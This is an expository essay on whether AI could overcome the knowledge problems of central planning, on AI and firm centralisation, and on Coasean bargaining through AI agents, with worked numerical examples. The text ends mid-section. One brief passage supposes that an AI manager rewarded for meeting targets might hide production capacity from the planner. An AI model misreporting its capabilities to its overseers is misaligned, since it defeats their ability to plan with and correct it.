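Suppose a steelworks can make 100 tonnes a year, but in half the years a breakdown cuts this to 90. The planner sets the target at whatever capacity the manager reports, and pays a bonus of 10 for meeting it. A manager who reports 100 earns the bonus only in years without a breakdown, which averages 5 a year. A manager who reports 90 earns it every year. In good years this manager will also stop at 90 tonnes, because producing 100 would reveal the true capacity and raise the next target. Even if the planner's computer finds the best possible plan for the reported capacity,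 that plan will leave out the extra 10 tonnes the steelworks could make in good years.

Soviet managers had a similar reason to hide capacity, because planners often based a new target on the previous year's output. They also had reason to waste materials. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, wrote in a fiercely anti-socialist foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that planners set a factory's profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10 percent, a factory that spent 100 would earn 10, and one that spent 150 on the same goods would earn 15.

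Shalizi thought there was no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners, but a well-designed bonus can help. Suppose the planner pays the manager 2 for each tonne promised and 1 for each extra tonne delivered, and deducts 3 for each tonne that falls short. If the works can reliably make 100 tonnes, honesty pays best:

| Tonnes promised | Payment for the promise | Adjustment for delivering 100 | Total |
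|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 240 | −60 | 180 |

The Soviet government tried bonuses of roughly this kind in the 1970s. But an honest answer this year lets the planner demand more next year, so the manager will be honest only if the planner can credibly promise not to use the answer that way. The rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's model had the same trouble credibly promising to keep sharing their wealth.

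Auctions can also give bidders a reason to be honest about what an item is worth to them. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the sealed-bid second-price auction as an example of a central authority that collects private information. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A factory that values a machine at 100 gains nothing by bidding 80, because its bid does not set the price it pays, and it could lose the machine to a rival that bids 90. But the planner must then let factories keep money and spend it as they choose, which brings back part of the market.

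Markets can also give people a reason to misstate their costs or preferences. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when only a few people trade, no mechanism can at once guarantee an efficient outcome, leave everyone free to stay out, and always make honesty each person's best choice. Competition reduces the incentive to lie because a seller who overstates costs may lose the sale to another seller.

Advanced AI would make it much easier for a planner to check managers' reports of how much their plants can produce. The planner could measure a steelworks' output directly or compare it with similar works, and could replace the manager with an AI system. An AI manager rewarded for meeting targets might hide capacity, as a human manager might, but one that only carried out the planner's instructions would not.

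Checking reports works only where the planner has independent evidence. Fernández Salguero also simulated people who exaggerated their needs by 15 to 140 percent, and found that audits and penalties made lying unprofitable on average. But the simulated auditor had an independent estimate of each person's true need. A planner can get such an estimate more easily for a steelworks' capacity than for what a person wants.

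### What nobody knows until people choose

Goldstein and Salib accept that computers can aggregate far more information than any human planner could, but think it is unclear how AI would replace markets in eliciting that information from people. Much of what consumers and workers know is tacit. They cannot easily describe it, but they act on it when they choose between real products at real prices.

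Goldstein and Salib also consider a stronger claim, that some of this information does not exist until people choose. A nurse may not know whether she would give up her Saturdays for an extra 200 dollars until a hospital offers her the money. If so, a survey would miss this information even if everyone answered honestly.

Hayek made the stronger claim in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), where he described competition as a way of discovering facts that people would otherwise not know or not use. A bakery does not know how cheaply it can make bread until a rival undercuts it and it has to find savings. He added that if anyone already knew all the facts economists take as given, competition would be a very wasteful way to adjust to them.

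This argument would weaken if an AI system could reliably predict the nurse's answer, or work out the bakery's savings without a rival, because competition would then lose some of its value as a means of discovery. Economists of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, usually reply that people who propose AI planning mistake a problem of discovery for one of calculation. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), a recent work in this tradition, restates Mises's problem in formal logic, asking whether any allocation in an economy achieves a given policy goal. But it covers only human policymakers, who have the limits that Mises and Hayek described, and not AI planners. How far those limits would also apply to advanced AI is largely an empirical question about how well it predicts choices that people have not yet faced.

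### Watching behaviour instead of prices

A planner with enough cameras, sensors and purchase records might try to replace prices by watching what people do. Companies already learn a great deal about their customers this way, but most of the behaviour they observe is a response to prices. If a shop gives umbrellas away and 1,000 people take one, the planner learns that they would rather have an umbrella than not, but not how many would give up a meal for it. The planner therefore cannot tell whether the materials should go to umbrellas or to kitchens.

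People would reveal more about what they want if choosing one product meant giving up another. The planner could give everyone the same number of tokens to spend as they liked, and vary the prices. Shalizi argues that this would simply be a market, which Mises and Lange both allowed for in consumer goods. The most plausible form of AI planning would therefore keep shops and prices for consumers and use AI to decide what factories make and how. Online ratings and similar signals could add information, but Shalizi thinks they suit films and software better than tomatoes or tractors. Another copy of a film costs almost nothing to make, so nobody has to ration copies.

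Observation is least useful for goods that do not exist yet. Records of how people used film cameras would not have shown how many photographs they would take once each one was free. AI could make forecasts from similar products, and a planner could pay for small trials. Governments have often backed new technology successfully, including satellite navigation and early microelectronics. But someone must decide which ideas deserve a trial. In a market, an inventor needs only one willing investor, even if nearly every expert thinks the idea is mistaken. A planner could copy this by giving many independent teams their own budgets, but the teams would then be making those decisions instead of the planner.

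Watching people also changes what they do. Suppose a planner bases each household's heating allowance on how much it used last winter. A family that needs 80 units may open the windows and use 100 to keep a larger allowance for a colder year. Its behaviour then misleads the planner, as the steelworks manager's false report did. If the family had to pay for each unit, this would cost it the price of 20 extra units every winter. Observing people secretly would prevent the problem only until they noticed that their allowances depended on how much they used.

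The planner must also decide how much weight to give each person's wants. A market gives more weight to people with more money. A planner has to choose the relative value of every product, such as how many towels are worth one more sheet. Shalizi doubts that voters could do this for millions of goods. They could vote on a summary, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which would depend on the officials' own values. AI could learn each citizen's preferences and fill in the details more faithfully, but it could not settle disagreements between citizens without a rule that someone had chosen.

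### What a well-informed planner would do

Even a planner who overcame all four obstacles might not use the knowledge to benefit the public. Acemoglu points to the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. Better data could have made seizing it easier. Dispersed knowledge protects people partly by limiting what a ruler can find and take from them. AI could remove that protection even if it never made central planning work better than the market.

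Acemoglu also worries that private companies will centralise information instead. A large share of humanity might rely on the same AI model, and companies that control data could keep new competitors out. He therefore thinks that people who value decentralisation, as Hayek did, may now have to support regulation.

Goldstein and Salib ask what an AI planner would add even if it worked. By the first welfare theorem, markets without serious failures are already efficient, so the case for planning is mainly limited to areas where markets fail, such as pollution.

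A company has a much easier task than a national planner because it can judge its plans by their profit and buy what it needs at prices set by other people's choices. Mises made a similar point about state-owned firms in market economies, which could calculate only because they were surrounded by private ones. AI could therefore centralise many decisions inside large companies long before any government could use it to replace the markets between them.

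## Whether AI moves decisions from local managers to headquarters

A company with many branches faces a smaller version of the planner's problem. It can leave decisions to the people on the spot, or collect what they know and decide centrally. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled this choice and predict that AI will bring larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

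### Who should own the cafés

The model has two café managers and a headquarters, which might supply the brand and the recipes. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so whoever owns a café holds the decision rights over it, meaning the authority to decide how it is used where the contract leaves that open.

The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an investment that a contract cannot specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. After investing, they earn their income and bargain over how to divide it. A manager puts in all of her own effort but gets only part of what it earns, so she tends to invest too little, and so do the others. The best ownership arrangement is the one that most reduces this underinvestment.

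What each party gets depends on what it could earn without the others. The model uses a standard rule, the Shapley value, which gives each party the amount it adds when it joins the business, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. A manager joins last in a third of these orders. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining half, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because the model assumes that the two managers cannot work together without headquarters.

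Suppose some extra effort by a manager adds an amount v to what she and headquarters can earn from her café. Two numbers then determine how ownership affects her reward:

- λ is the gain from coordination. If headquarters controls both cafés, her effort adds λ × v instead of v.
- α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of v that she could earn without headquarters if she owned her café.

| Part of the manager's reward | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns one |
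|---|---|---|
| Joining the complete business | Same in both cases | Same in both cases |
| Working with headquarters only | λv / 6 | v / 6 |
| Working alone | 0 | αv / 2 |

A manager who owns no café has nothing to work with alone, so that part of her reward is zero. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

λv / 6 > v / 6 + αv / 2

Multiplying by 6 and dividing by v gives λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so if this condition holds, central ownership produces more in total.

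When v = 60 and λ = 1.5, a manager who can achieve little alone (α = 0.1) gets 15 from the parts of her reward that depend on ownership under central ownership, and 13 if she owns the café. If α is 0.5, she gets 15 under central ownership and 25 if she owns the café. The threshold for λ is 1.3 when α is 0.1 and 2.5 when α is 0.5.

This condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. When α is 0.5, the managers invest more if they own the cafés, but headquarters may invest less, for example in a forecasting system that would have served both. If headquarters' investment is valuable enough, central ownership is still better. A λ below the threshold therefore doesn't settle which form of ownership is better.

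The three parties also work together under either arrangement. Ownership matters in the model because it changes how much they invest beforehand, not because headquarters makes better decisions than the managers would.

### Knowledge that stays with the manager

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge. Each manager knows things about her café, and it earns nothing without that knowledge. Suppose nobody can take this knowledge from her.

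Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it cannot run the second one if it falls out with the second manager. If it works with the first manager alone, it gains nothing from owning the other café. Her effort then adds only v, so the λ in the table disappears. Her reward from the two lower rows is v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 if she owns the café. If v is 60 and α is 0.1, she gets 10 under central ownership and 13 as owner. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, because a café is worthless to it without the manager's knowledge. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large the gain from coordination is.

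If AI can record what the manager knows in a form the company can own, headquarters can acquire the café and the knowledge together, and λ re-enters the comparison. This removes the reason local ownership always won, but central ownership still wins only if λ > 1 + 3α.

Some companies moved knowledge to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and by 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for each store. Central managers chose what every store sold and in what quantity.

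AI can also learn skills that nobody has written down. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents at a software company. An AI assistant raised the productivity of novices and low-skilled workers by 34 percent but had little effect on the most skilled. One would expect this result if the assistant passed on what the best agents already knew.

Much of what a company knows is still hard to collect. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (2026) describes it as scattered across software, paper documents and people's experience. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) adds that companies rely on exceptions, judgement and a history of repairs as well as written procedures, and that staff may deliberately keep quiet about failures. An AI system that has read only the written procedures may apply a rule where experienced employees would break it.

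People may also stop learning the things that the system records. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI agents weaken people's incentive to learn. Because people add to shared knowledge as they learn for themselves, it shrinks and could eventually disappear. Similarly, if a café chain's managers stopped studying their neighbourhoods, headquarters' records would become increasingly outdated, unless AI could study the neighbourhoods itself.

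### How many cafés headquarters can handle

Even if headquarters could obtain every manager's knowledge, it might not be able to use it all. In a larger version of the model there are N managers, and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

With two cafés and the capacity to handle both, this becomes λ > 1 + 3α, as before. The table shows the threshold for 100 cafés when α is 0.2.

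| Cafés headquarters can handle (K) | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

When headquarters can handle only ten cafés, the managers of the other 90 have given up ownership and get no coordination in return. To make up for this loss, coordination would have to multiply the value of the ten managers' effort twelvefold. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a gain of just over 20 percent is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the number headquarters can handle to rise because AI systems can read far more of a company's records at once than a person can, and can look up the rest as needed.

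The comparison is only between owning all the cafés and owning none. A headquarters that could handle ten cafés might own ten, and by the same formula its threshold would be about 1.24. Limited capacity therefore explains why a town has several small chains better than it explains why a town has independent cafés. On this reading, AI would change how large a chain can grow before its headquarters can no longer keep track of its cafés.

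Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same λ however many cafés take part, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Two cafés in the same street may have much to coordinate, such as deliveries and staff, while two in different countries may have little to coordinate beyond their branding.

### Know-how that leaves headquarters

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's comment on the model, argues that AI could just as well move decisions away from headquarters. In many franchises, a manual already covers the local decisions, while headquarters has the unwritten skills, such as marketing and managing suppliers. If AI can copy those skills, a café owner could forecast demand and plan stock without joining a chain.

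AI may also give individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. In the model, both changes raise α, because a manager who can do more without headquarters gains more from owning her café. If headquarters can handle all 100 cafés, raising α from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the threshold for λ from about 1.2 to about 1.9. AI could raise both K and α, and the model does not determine which would rise faster.

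Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge could spread to the branches. They reply that centralisation would still be more attractive where the gains from coordination are large and managers can achieve little alone. But this assumes a low α, and Goldfarb argues that AI would raise α.

Recent research on young firms gives Goldfarb some support. In *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, Beraja and Talamàs (2026) asked what would happen if new businesses started out knowing what old ones have learned. American business premises that opened before 1977 are about three times as large as the average and are expected to last 68 years, compared with an average of ten. Beraja and Talamàs calculate that closing this gap could roughly double the country's output, with about three quarters of the gain coming from having more firms. This is an estimate of the full potential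 of faster learning, not a forecast. IESE's *AI’s economic impact may lie in codifying organizational knowledge* (2026) explains that new firms need not obtain anyone's secrets, since written knowledge also spreads through former employees, courses, suppliers and consultants.

The opposite could happen if companies keep what they record to themselves. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace early productivity gains from AI to durable knowledge specific to the firm that built it. Such knowledge may not stay there. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs observe that an AI system stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and that these move easily from one machine to another. They also ask how long a rival's AI would take to work out a company's valuable know-how. If any competitor could reconstruct a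 chain's methods, the chain would have little advantage over an independent café.

All of this depends on who can use the best AI. Goldfarb expects access to spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and mobile phones, and finds no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's work to expect otherwise. He adds that this spread depends on several developers continuing to compete and on regulators allowing open models. If one company kept the best system for itself, α would stay low for everyone else.

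The evidence from past use of computers is mixed. Mrs. Fields and Walmart used them to centralise decisions, but *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites earlier research by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt that found information technology had decentralised firms. Sam Altman has predicted companies worth a billion dollars with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a sign of centralisation, since one person would make decisions that used to occupy thousands. Goldfarb replies that it could equally be radical decentralisation, since individuals could then compete with large corporations. The answer depends on how many such companies there would be. Goldfarb also warns that wide access to the same tools could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

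### Rare cases, delays and the law

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several limits to their argument. AI may do badly in rare situations that leave little data, and in work that relies on dexterity or on reading a customer's face. They expect people's advantage in these areas to shrink as AI becomes able to learn from fewer examples, so it is a reason to expect some decisions to stay local for longer, but not permanently.

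Delay is a more lasting obstacle, since no signal travels faster than light. A rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions, and a drone in combat may have milliseconds to respond. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes a related problem, where a central view that covers more places allows better coordination but arrives later. A head office that waited for reports from every café before deciding how much to bake that day would be working from old figures.

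Delay is a reason to make decisions on the spot, but the local manager need not make them. Headquarters could put a copy of its AI in every café, where it would respond at once and follow the company's instructions. Companies have usually had to trust whoever was close enough to react quickly with some authority, but copies of an AI system would let them react quickly while headquarters kept that authority.

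Contracts would also remain incomplete in an economy run by AI, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that separate AI agents might need their own authority, as managers do now. That seems likely if the agents have different owners or goals. But copies that share one goal would have no conflicting interests to protect, so the economic model's reason for giving each of them ownership would no longer apply.

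Law and public preference could preserve human authority even where it is inefficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence. Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these exceptions would cover a shrinking share of the economy. They wrote in their September 2025 draft that AI "shifts" the best place for control, but softened this slightly to "can shift" in the abstract of the published chapter.

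### Workers, solvers and AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models people who differ only in how many problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become "workers", who take on jobs and pass the hard cases to more knowledgeable "solvers". The model has no headquarters that bargains with managers.

If a worker can solve a fraction z of problems and each request for help takes a fraction h of a solver's time, one solver can support

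n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. Suppose a request takes half of a solver's available time. Workers who solve 60 percent of their problems each need a fifth of the solver's time, so one solver can support five of them. If they solve 80 percent, one solver can support ten.

AI then adds a large number of agents that all have the same knowledge, and any firm can rent them as either workers or solvers. An earlier version of the paper, by Ide and Talamàs (2024), also traced the effects on firms. It compared "basic" AI, which knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, with "advanced" AI, which knows as much as someone who was a solver. Even the advanced AI fails at some problems that the best people can solve, so it falls short of AI that can do nearly all human work.

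Basic AI takes over routine jobs, and the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. Firms become smaller, and each solver supports fewer workers. Advanced AI has the opposite effect. It takes over some of the solving, the least knowledgeable solvers return to routine work, and firms become larger. The table gives the paper's simulated number of firms in a population of 100 million. It also gives the largest team one solver can support, calculated from the formula above.

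| | Before AI | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems AI can solve | – | 42.5% | 85% |
| Firms with workers and solvers (millions) | 23.6 | 46.7 | 29.3 |
| Most workers, human or AI, per solver | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |

Ide and Talamàs describe the firms that advanced AI creates as more decentralised. This seems to contradict Brynjolfsson and Hitzig because the two papers define decentralisation differently, though both models predict that advanced AI leads to larger firms. Ide and Talamàs measure decentralisation by how many workers a solver can support, because a large team is possible only if its members solve most problems without asking for help. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig define it by who owns the assets and therefore has the final say.

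A café chain could make decisions locally and still be under central authority. AI agents in each café might settle 85 percent of problems without contacting head office, while head office owned the cafés and could overrule the agents at any time. The human manager of each café might neither make those decisions nor have the authority to overrule them.

Ide and Talamàs also show that, in their main case, the most knowledgeable people always benefit from AI that can work independently, because they can apply their expertise through many cheap agents. The least knowledgeable benefit only if the AI is good enough. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable gain most, since it helps them without competing for their jobs, but total output is lower. These results change as AI approaches the ability to solve every problem, at which point even the most knowledgeable people lose. If there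 is also more computing capacity than jobs to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### From one company to a whole economy

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present their model as a reason to reconsider Hayek's argument about entire economies. Goldfarb has doubts about applying the model this broadly. He adds that if doing so were valid, the possibility of decentralisation would equally be a reason to expect a new era of democratic capitalism, but he leaves the question to others.

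The result probably does not carry over directly to national planning. The model measures success by the income to be divided, and a planner who had replaced markets would lack the prices needed to calculate it. The managers and headquarters in the model also agree on who will own the cafés, whereas citizens cannot usually decline a national plan. And a real chain that centralised too much would lose customers to rivals, but a planner who runs everything has no domestic competitor.

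The gain from coordination probably also falls as the range of activities widens. Two cafés in one chain can share recipes, deliveries and staff. A café and a steelworks have little to coordinate beyond what prices already coordinate, so λ may be close to 1 for most pairs of businesses in an economy. The model therefore gives reasonable grounds for expecting larger companies in industries such as retailing, where branches depend heavily on one another, but much weaker grounds for expecting a single planner for the whole economy.

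Larger companies could still weaken people's influence. Besides the lobbying that Kulveit and colleagues describe, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that firms running AI systems could control much of what the public reads. Managers could also lose income. Suppose the business earns 120 whoever owns the two cafés. If the managers own them, each could earn 20 alone, or 40 with headquarters. If headquarters owns both, it could earn 80 with one manager but nothing without managers, and the managers could earn nothing without headquarters. Under the model's rule for dividing income, each manager receives about 43 if the managers own the cafés and about 27 if headquarters does.

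A manager whose share is 27 still has some bargaining power, because headquarters needs her. Suppose AI lets headquarters, which owns both cafés, earn 110 with no managers and 115 with one. Each manager's share then falls to 2.5. Total income is 120 in all three cases, so a model that ranks arrangements by total income would rank them equally.

The case for headquarters also assumes that managers cannot cooperate without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig justify this partly by the number of communication links required. By their count, 100 cafés would need 9,900 links to deal directly with one another, compared with 100 links to a central office. Goldfarb points out that online marketplaces such as Amazon's already coordinate payments and deliveries for millions of small sellers who make their own business decisions. If AI agents could manage those 9,900 links cheaply, independent cafés might get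 much of the gain from coordination without giving up ownership.

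## What cheaper bargaining through AI agents can and cannot fix

An AI agent that managed those 9,900 links cheaply would cut transaction costs. Ronald Coase used these costs in 1937 to explain why firms exist, and in 1960 to explain why private agreements so rarely settle conflicts over harms such as pollution.

### Costs inside and outside the firm

Markets can coordinate people well, yet most workers spend the day following a manager's instructions. Coase's explanation was that using a market takes effort. A buyer has to learn prices, negotiate, write a contract and check the result. An employer who hires someone for a year can skip most of this and tell them what to do next. But managing people also takes time and causes mistakes, so a firm grows only until organising one more job inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

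In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to do much of the work of using markets at very low cost. It is unclear whether firms would then buy more from outside, because the same technology makes firms cheaper to run. Suppose a company needs some design work. The figures are illustrative and leave out the designer's pay.

| | Cost of arranging it outside | Cost of organising it inside | Cheaper option |
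|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 20 | Inside |
| AI helps most with contracts | 3 | 10 | Outside |
| AI helps most with management | 10 | 3 | Inside |

Telephones and the internet also lowered both costs, yet firms grew larger instead of dissolving into networks of contractors. One reason is that a manager can move an employee to another task when plans change, while a contractor works to a specification. Hardly anyone can write a specification for open-ended work, such as research, that would let the buyer check the result, and faster communication doesn't make this easier. If both costs fell close to zero, the distinction between a firm and a network of contractors would matter less, because a thousand companies whose agents coordinated instantly could behave much like one.

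### A polluter and forty households

Coase's later argument applies to the factory that pours waste into a river. Suppose the waste costs 40 households downstream 30 dollars a month each, or 1,200 in total. Treating it would cost the factory 800, which is 400 less than the harm it would prevent.

If the law gives the households a right to clean water, the factory treats the waste, because buying their permission to pollute would cost at least 1,200 dollars. If the law lets the factory pollute, the households can pay the factory to stop. If each household pays 25 dollars, they raise 1,000 dollars, which leaves the factory 200 dollars better off and each household 5 dollars better off. The river is clean under either law, but each household is 25 dollars richer under the first.

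Suppose that organising the payment costs each household 15 dollars in time and legal fees. That adds up to 600 dollars, more than the 400 dollar gain from the deal, so if the factory has the right to pollute, the river stays dirty. If AI agents cut the cost to 1 dollar per household, the deal leaves 360 dollars to share and is worth making.

According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining is free, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start. Coase treated free bargaining as a benchmark, not a description of the world. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could bring the world much closer to that benchmark. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

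### What agents could do at each step

Search is the easiest part of bargaining for AI agents to improve. A person looking for a flat or a plumber looks at a few options, while an agent could read every review and ask hundreds of suppliers for a quote. Shahidi and colleagues expect the largest gains where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call.

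Better search would also make some neglected market designs practical, such as deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching people to jobs. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each employer holds on to the best applicant so far and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants try their next choice, and this repeats until every applicant is either held by an employer or out of choices. In the resulting matches, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. The procedure needs everyone to rank their options, which is exhausting with thousands of jobs, but an agent could build the ranking from a conversation.

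People often settle a negotiation because they are running out of time. An AI agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it could run many negotiations at once, or start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. It could also make deals too small for people to bother with. In Krier's example, a delivery truck's agent sees a fee for entering a street where residents want to avoid diesel fumes. If 60 households ask for 5 cents each, the agent pays 3 dollars or reroutes the truck, whichever is cheaper.

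For contracts that involve many people, Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one price for accepting a factory's emissions. Enforcement could also be partly automatic. A third party could hold the truck's payment in escrow until both sides had done what they promised, and a company that cheated would lose its reputation with other agents.

Krier doesn't think bargaining through AI agents would replace the state. If a delivery company refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay. Someone who intends to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal, so governments would still have to prohibit some things outright. Krier also accepts that nobody can enforce a contract against the government, the same problem that kept the rich from making a believable promise in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. He hopes that public records of deals and automated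 audits would help deter rulers from breaking their word, but they can help only if somebody can still punish the rulers who do.

Easier bargaining also creates problems. Suppose 100 people apply for 100 jobs. When an application takes an evening, each person might send five, and an employer who receives one learns that the applicant is probably interested. If agents apply everywhere, each employer gets 100 applications that reveal nothing about interest. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to take effort, such as posting or applying. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), current technical standards let an agent reach a service, pay for it and prove its identity, but none determines who gets a resource that many agents want.

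### When people hide what a deal is worth to them

The households' deal can fail even if bargaining takes no time or effort. A household that claims not to mind the pollution pays nothing and still gets a clean river if the others pay. An AI agent would make the same claim for it, only faster. If 14 of the 40 households make this claim, the other 26 can offer at most 780, which is less than the treatment costs.

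The opposite problem arises if the households hold the right and treatment costs 2,000. Polluting and paying compensation is then efficient, but the factory needs all 40 households to consent, and any one of them can hold out for more money. Krier proposes that residents join a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the club makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that overstating this minimum would then risk the deal without raising anyone's payment.

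This is right for most members but not all. If everyone must consent, the common price has to satisfy the most reluctant household. Suppose 39 households enter 30 dollars and the last one, which would also accept 30, enters 45. Everyone gets 45 and the factory pays 1,800, so the last household gains by exaggerating. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, so that someone who claims a house is worth 10 million dollars to block a development would pay tax on 10 million. That would discourage exaggeration, but an authority would have to collect the tax from people who never agreed to it.

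Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer set of rules can remove this problem entirely. Their theorem concerns one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. If the two ranges of possible values overlap and any value within them can occur, no bargaining procedure can do all of the following:

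- complete every sale in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does
- let either person stay out if they expect to lose
- work without money from outside

The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, however many rounds or messages it has. For any procedure, one can imagine a broker who asks both people for their values, works out how each would have bargained, and imposes the same result. Anyone who could gain by lying to the broker could also have gained by bargaining differently. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which people report honestly, and it shows that none of these meets all three requirements. Two AI agents that exchange a million offers a second face the same limit, as long as each acts for its owner and knows something the other doesn't.

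Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the gain would average 1/6 per buyer-seller pair, counting pairs that don't trade as zero. An outsider could give both people a reason to report honestly by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, because neither could then improve their price by lying. But the outsider would lose an amount equal to the whole gain on each sale, which also averages 1/6 per pair, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough to make every worthwhile sale happen.

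Without a subsidy, the best result comes from a simple game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied. Both people name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, the sale goes ahead halfway between the two. With s for the seller's value and b for the buyer's, their best strategies are

seller asks 2s/3 + 1/4, buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
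|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Sale at 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 | No sale |

In the second case both would have gained from a sale at 0.50, but each held out for a slightly better price. A sale happens only when the offer is at least as high as the asking price, which requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least 1/4 (b − s ≥ 1/4).

A gap of size d between the two values occurs with density 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) over the gaps at which a sale happens. If every worthwhile sale happened, the integral would run from 0 to 1 and equal 1/6. Sales happen only when the gap is at least 1/4, so it runs from 1/4 to 1 and equals 9/64, or about 84 percent of the possible gain. The two people miss 7 out of every 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones. A fixed price of 1/2, which each person can only accept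 or refuse, would secure 75 percent of the possible gain.

The loss can be larger when values follow other patterns. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases no more than half. Competition reduces the loss. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of results showing that the loss shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The theorem therefore matters little to a shopper with many shops to choose from. It matters more for the conflicts that Krier hopes agents will settle, because a river has a limited number of factories, and a developer who needs one last house can't buy it from anyone else.

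AI could weaken the theorem's assumptions in two ways. If the factory's agent could infer from household records that clean water was worth 30 dollars to each family, it could demand 29.99 from each. The deal would go through, and the factory would get nearly all of the gain. People could also bind their agents to a procedure before they knew what a particular dispute would be worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work had found procedures of this kind that are fully efficient and need no subsidy, but some participants will expect to lose once they know their own values. Neighbours might sign up in advance because they expected to gain on average, but someone would then have to stop them from leaving when a dispute went against them.

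### Bargaining with unequal wealth

Bargaining also measures what people want by what they can pay. If the factory has the right to pollute and each household can spare only 15 dollars, their combined offer of 600 dollars is too low and the river stays dirty. If the households held the right to clean water, each could refuse any payment below 30 dollars, and the factory would treat the waste instead. Whether the river is clean therefore depends on who holds the legal right, even though bargaining is free.

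Krier acknowledges this, and adds that people usually demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He calls the choice of starting rights constitutional and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He would give each person's agent an equal vote on questions such as a neighbourhood's character. He also suggests vouchers or computing credits so that everyone can afford a capable agent.

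A voucher would give a poor household a better negotiator but no more money to negotiate with. Under Krier's road fees, drivers would tend to choose the streets whose residents asked for the least, and those would probably be the streets where people were short of cash. This lack of money would matter far more if advanced AI left most people with little income. If a worker has 5 and an owner has 295, the worker's agent can make every worthwhile deal with the owner's agent and the worker will still have almost no effect on what the economy produces.

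### Experiments with AI buyers and sellers

How well agents bargain for their owners is an empirical question. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes between agents that create value, agents that hand value to the other side, and agents that destroy value through delay or by accepting a loss. All three appear in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

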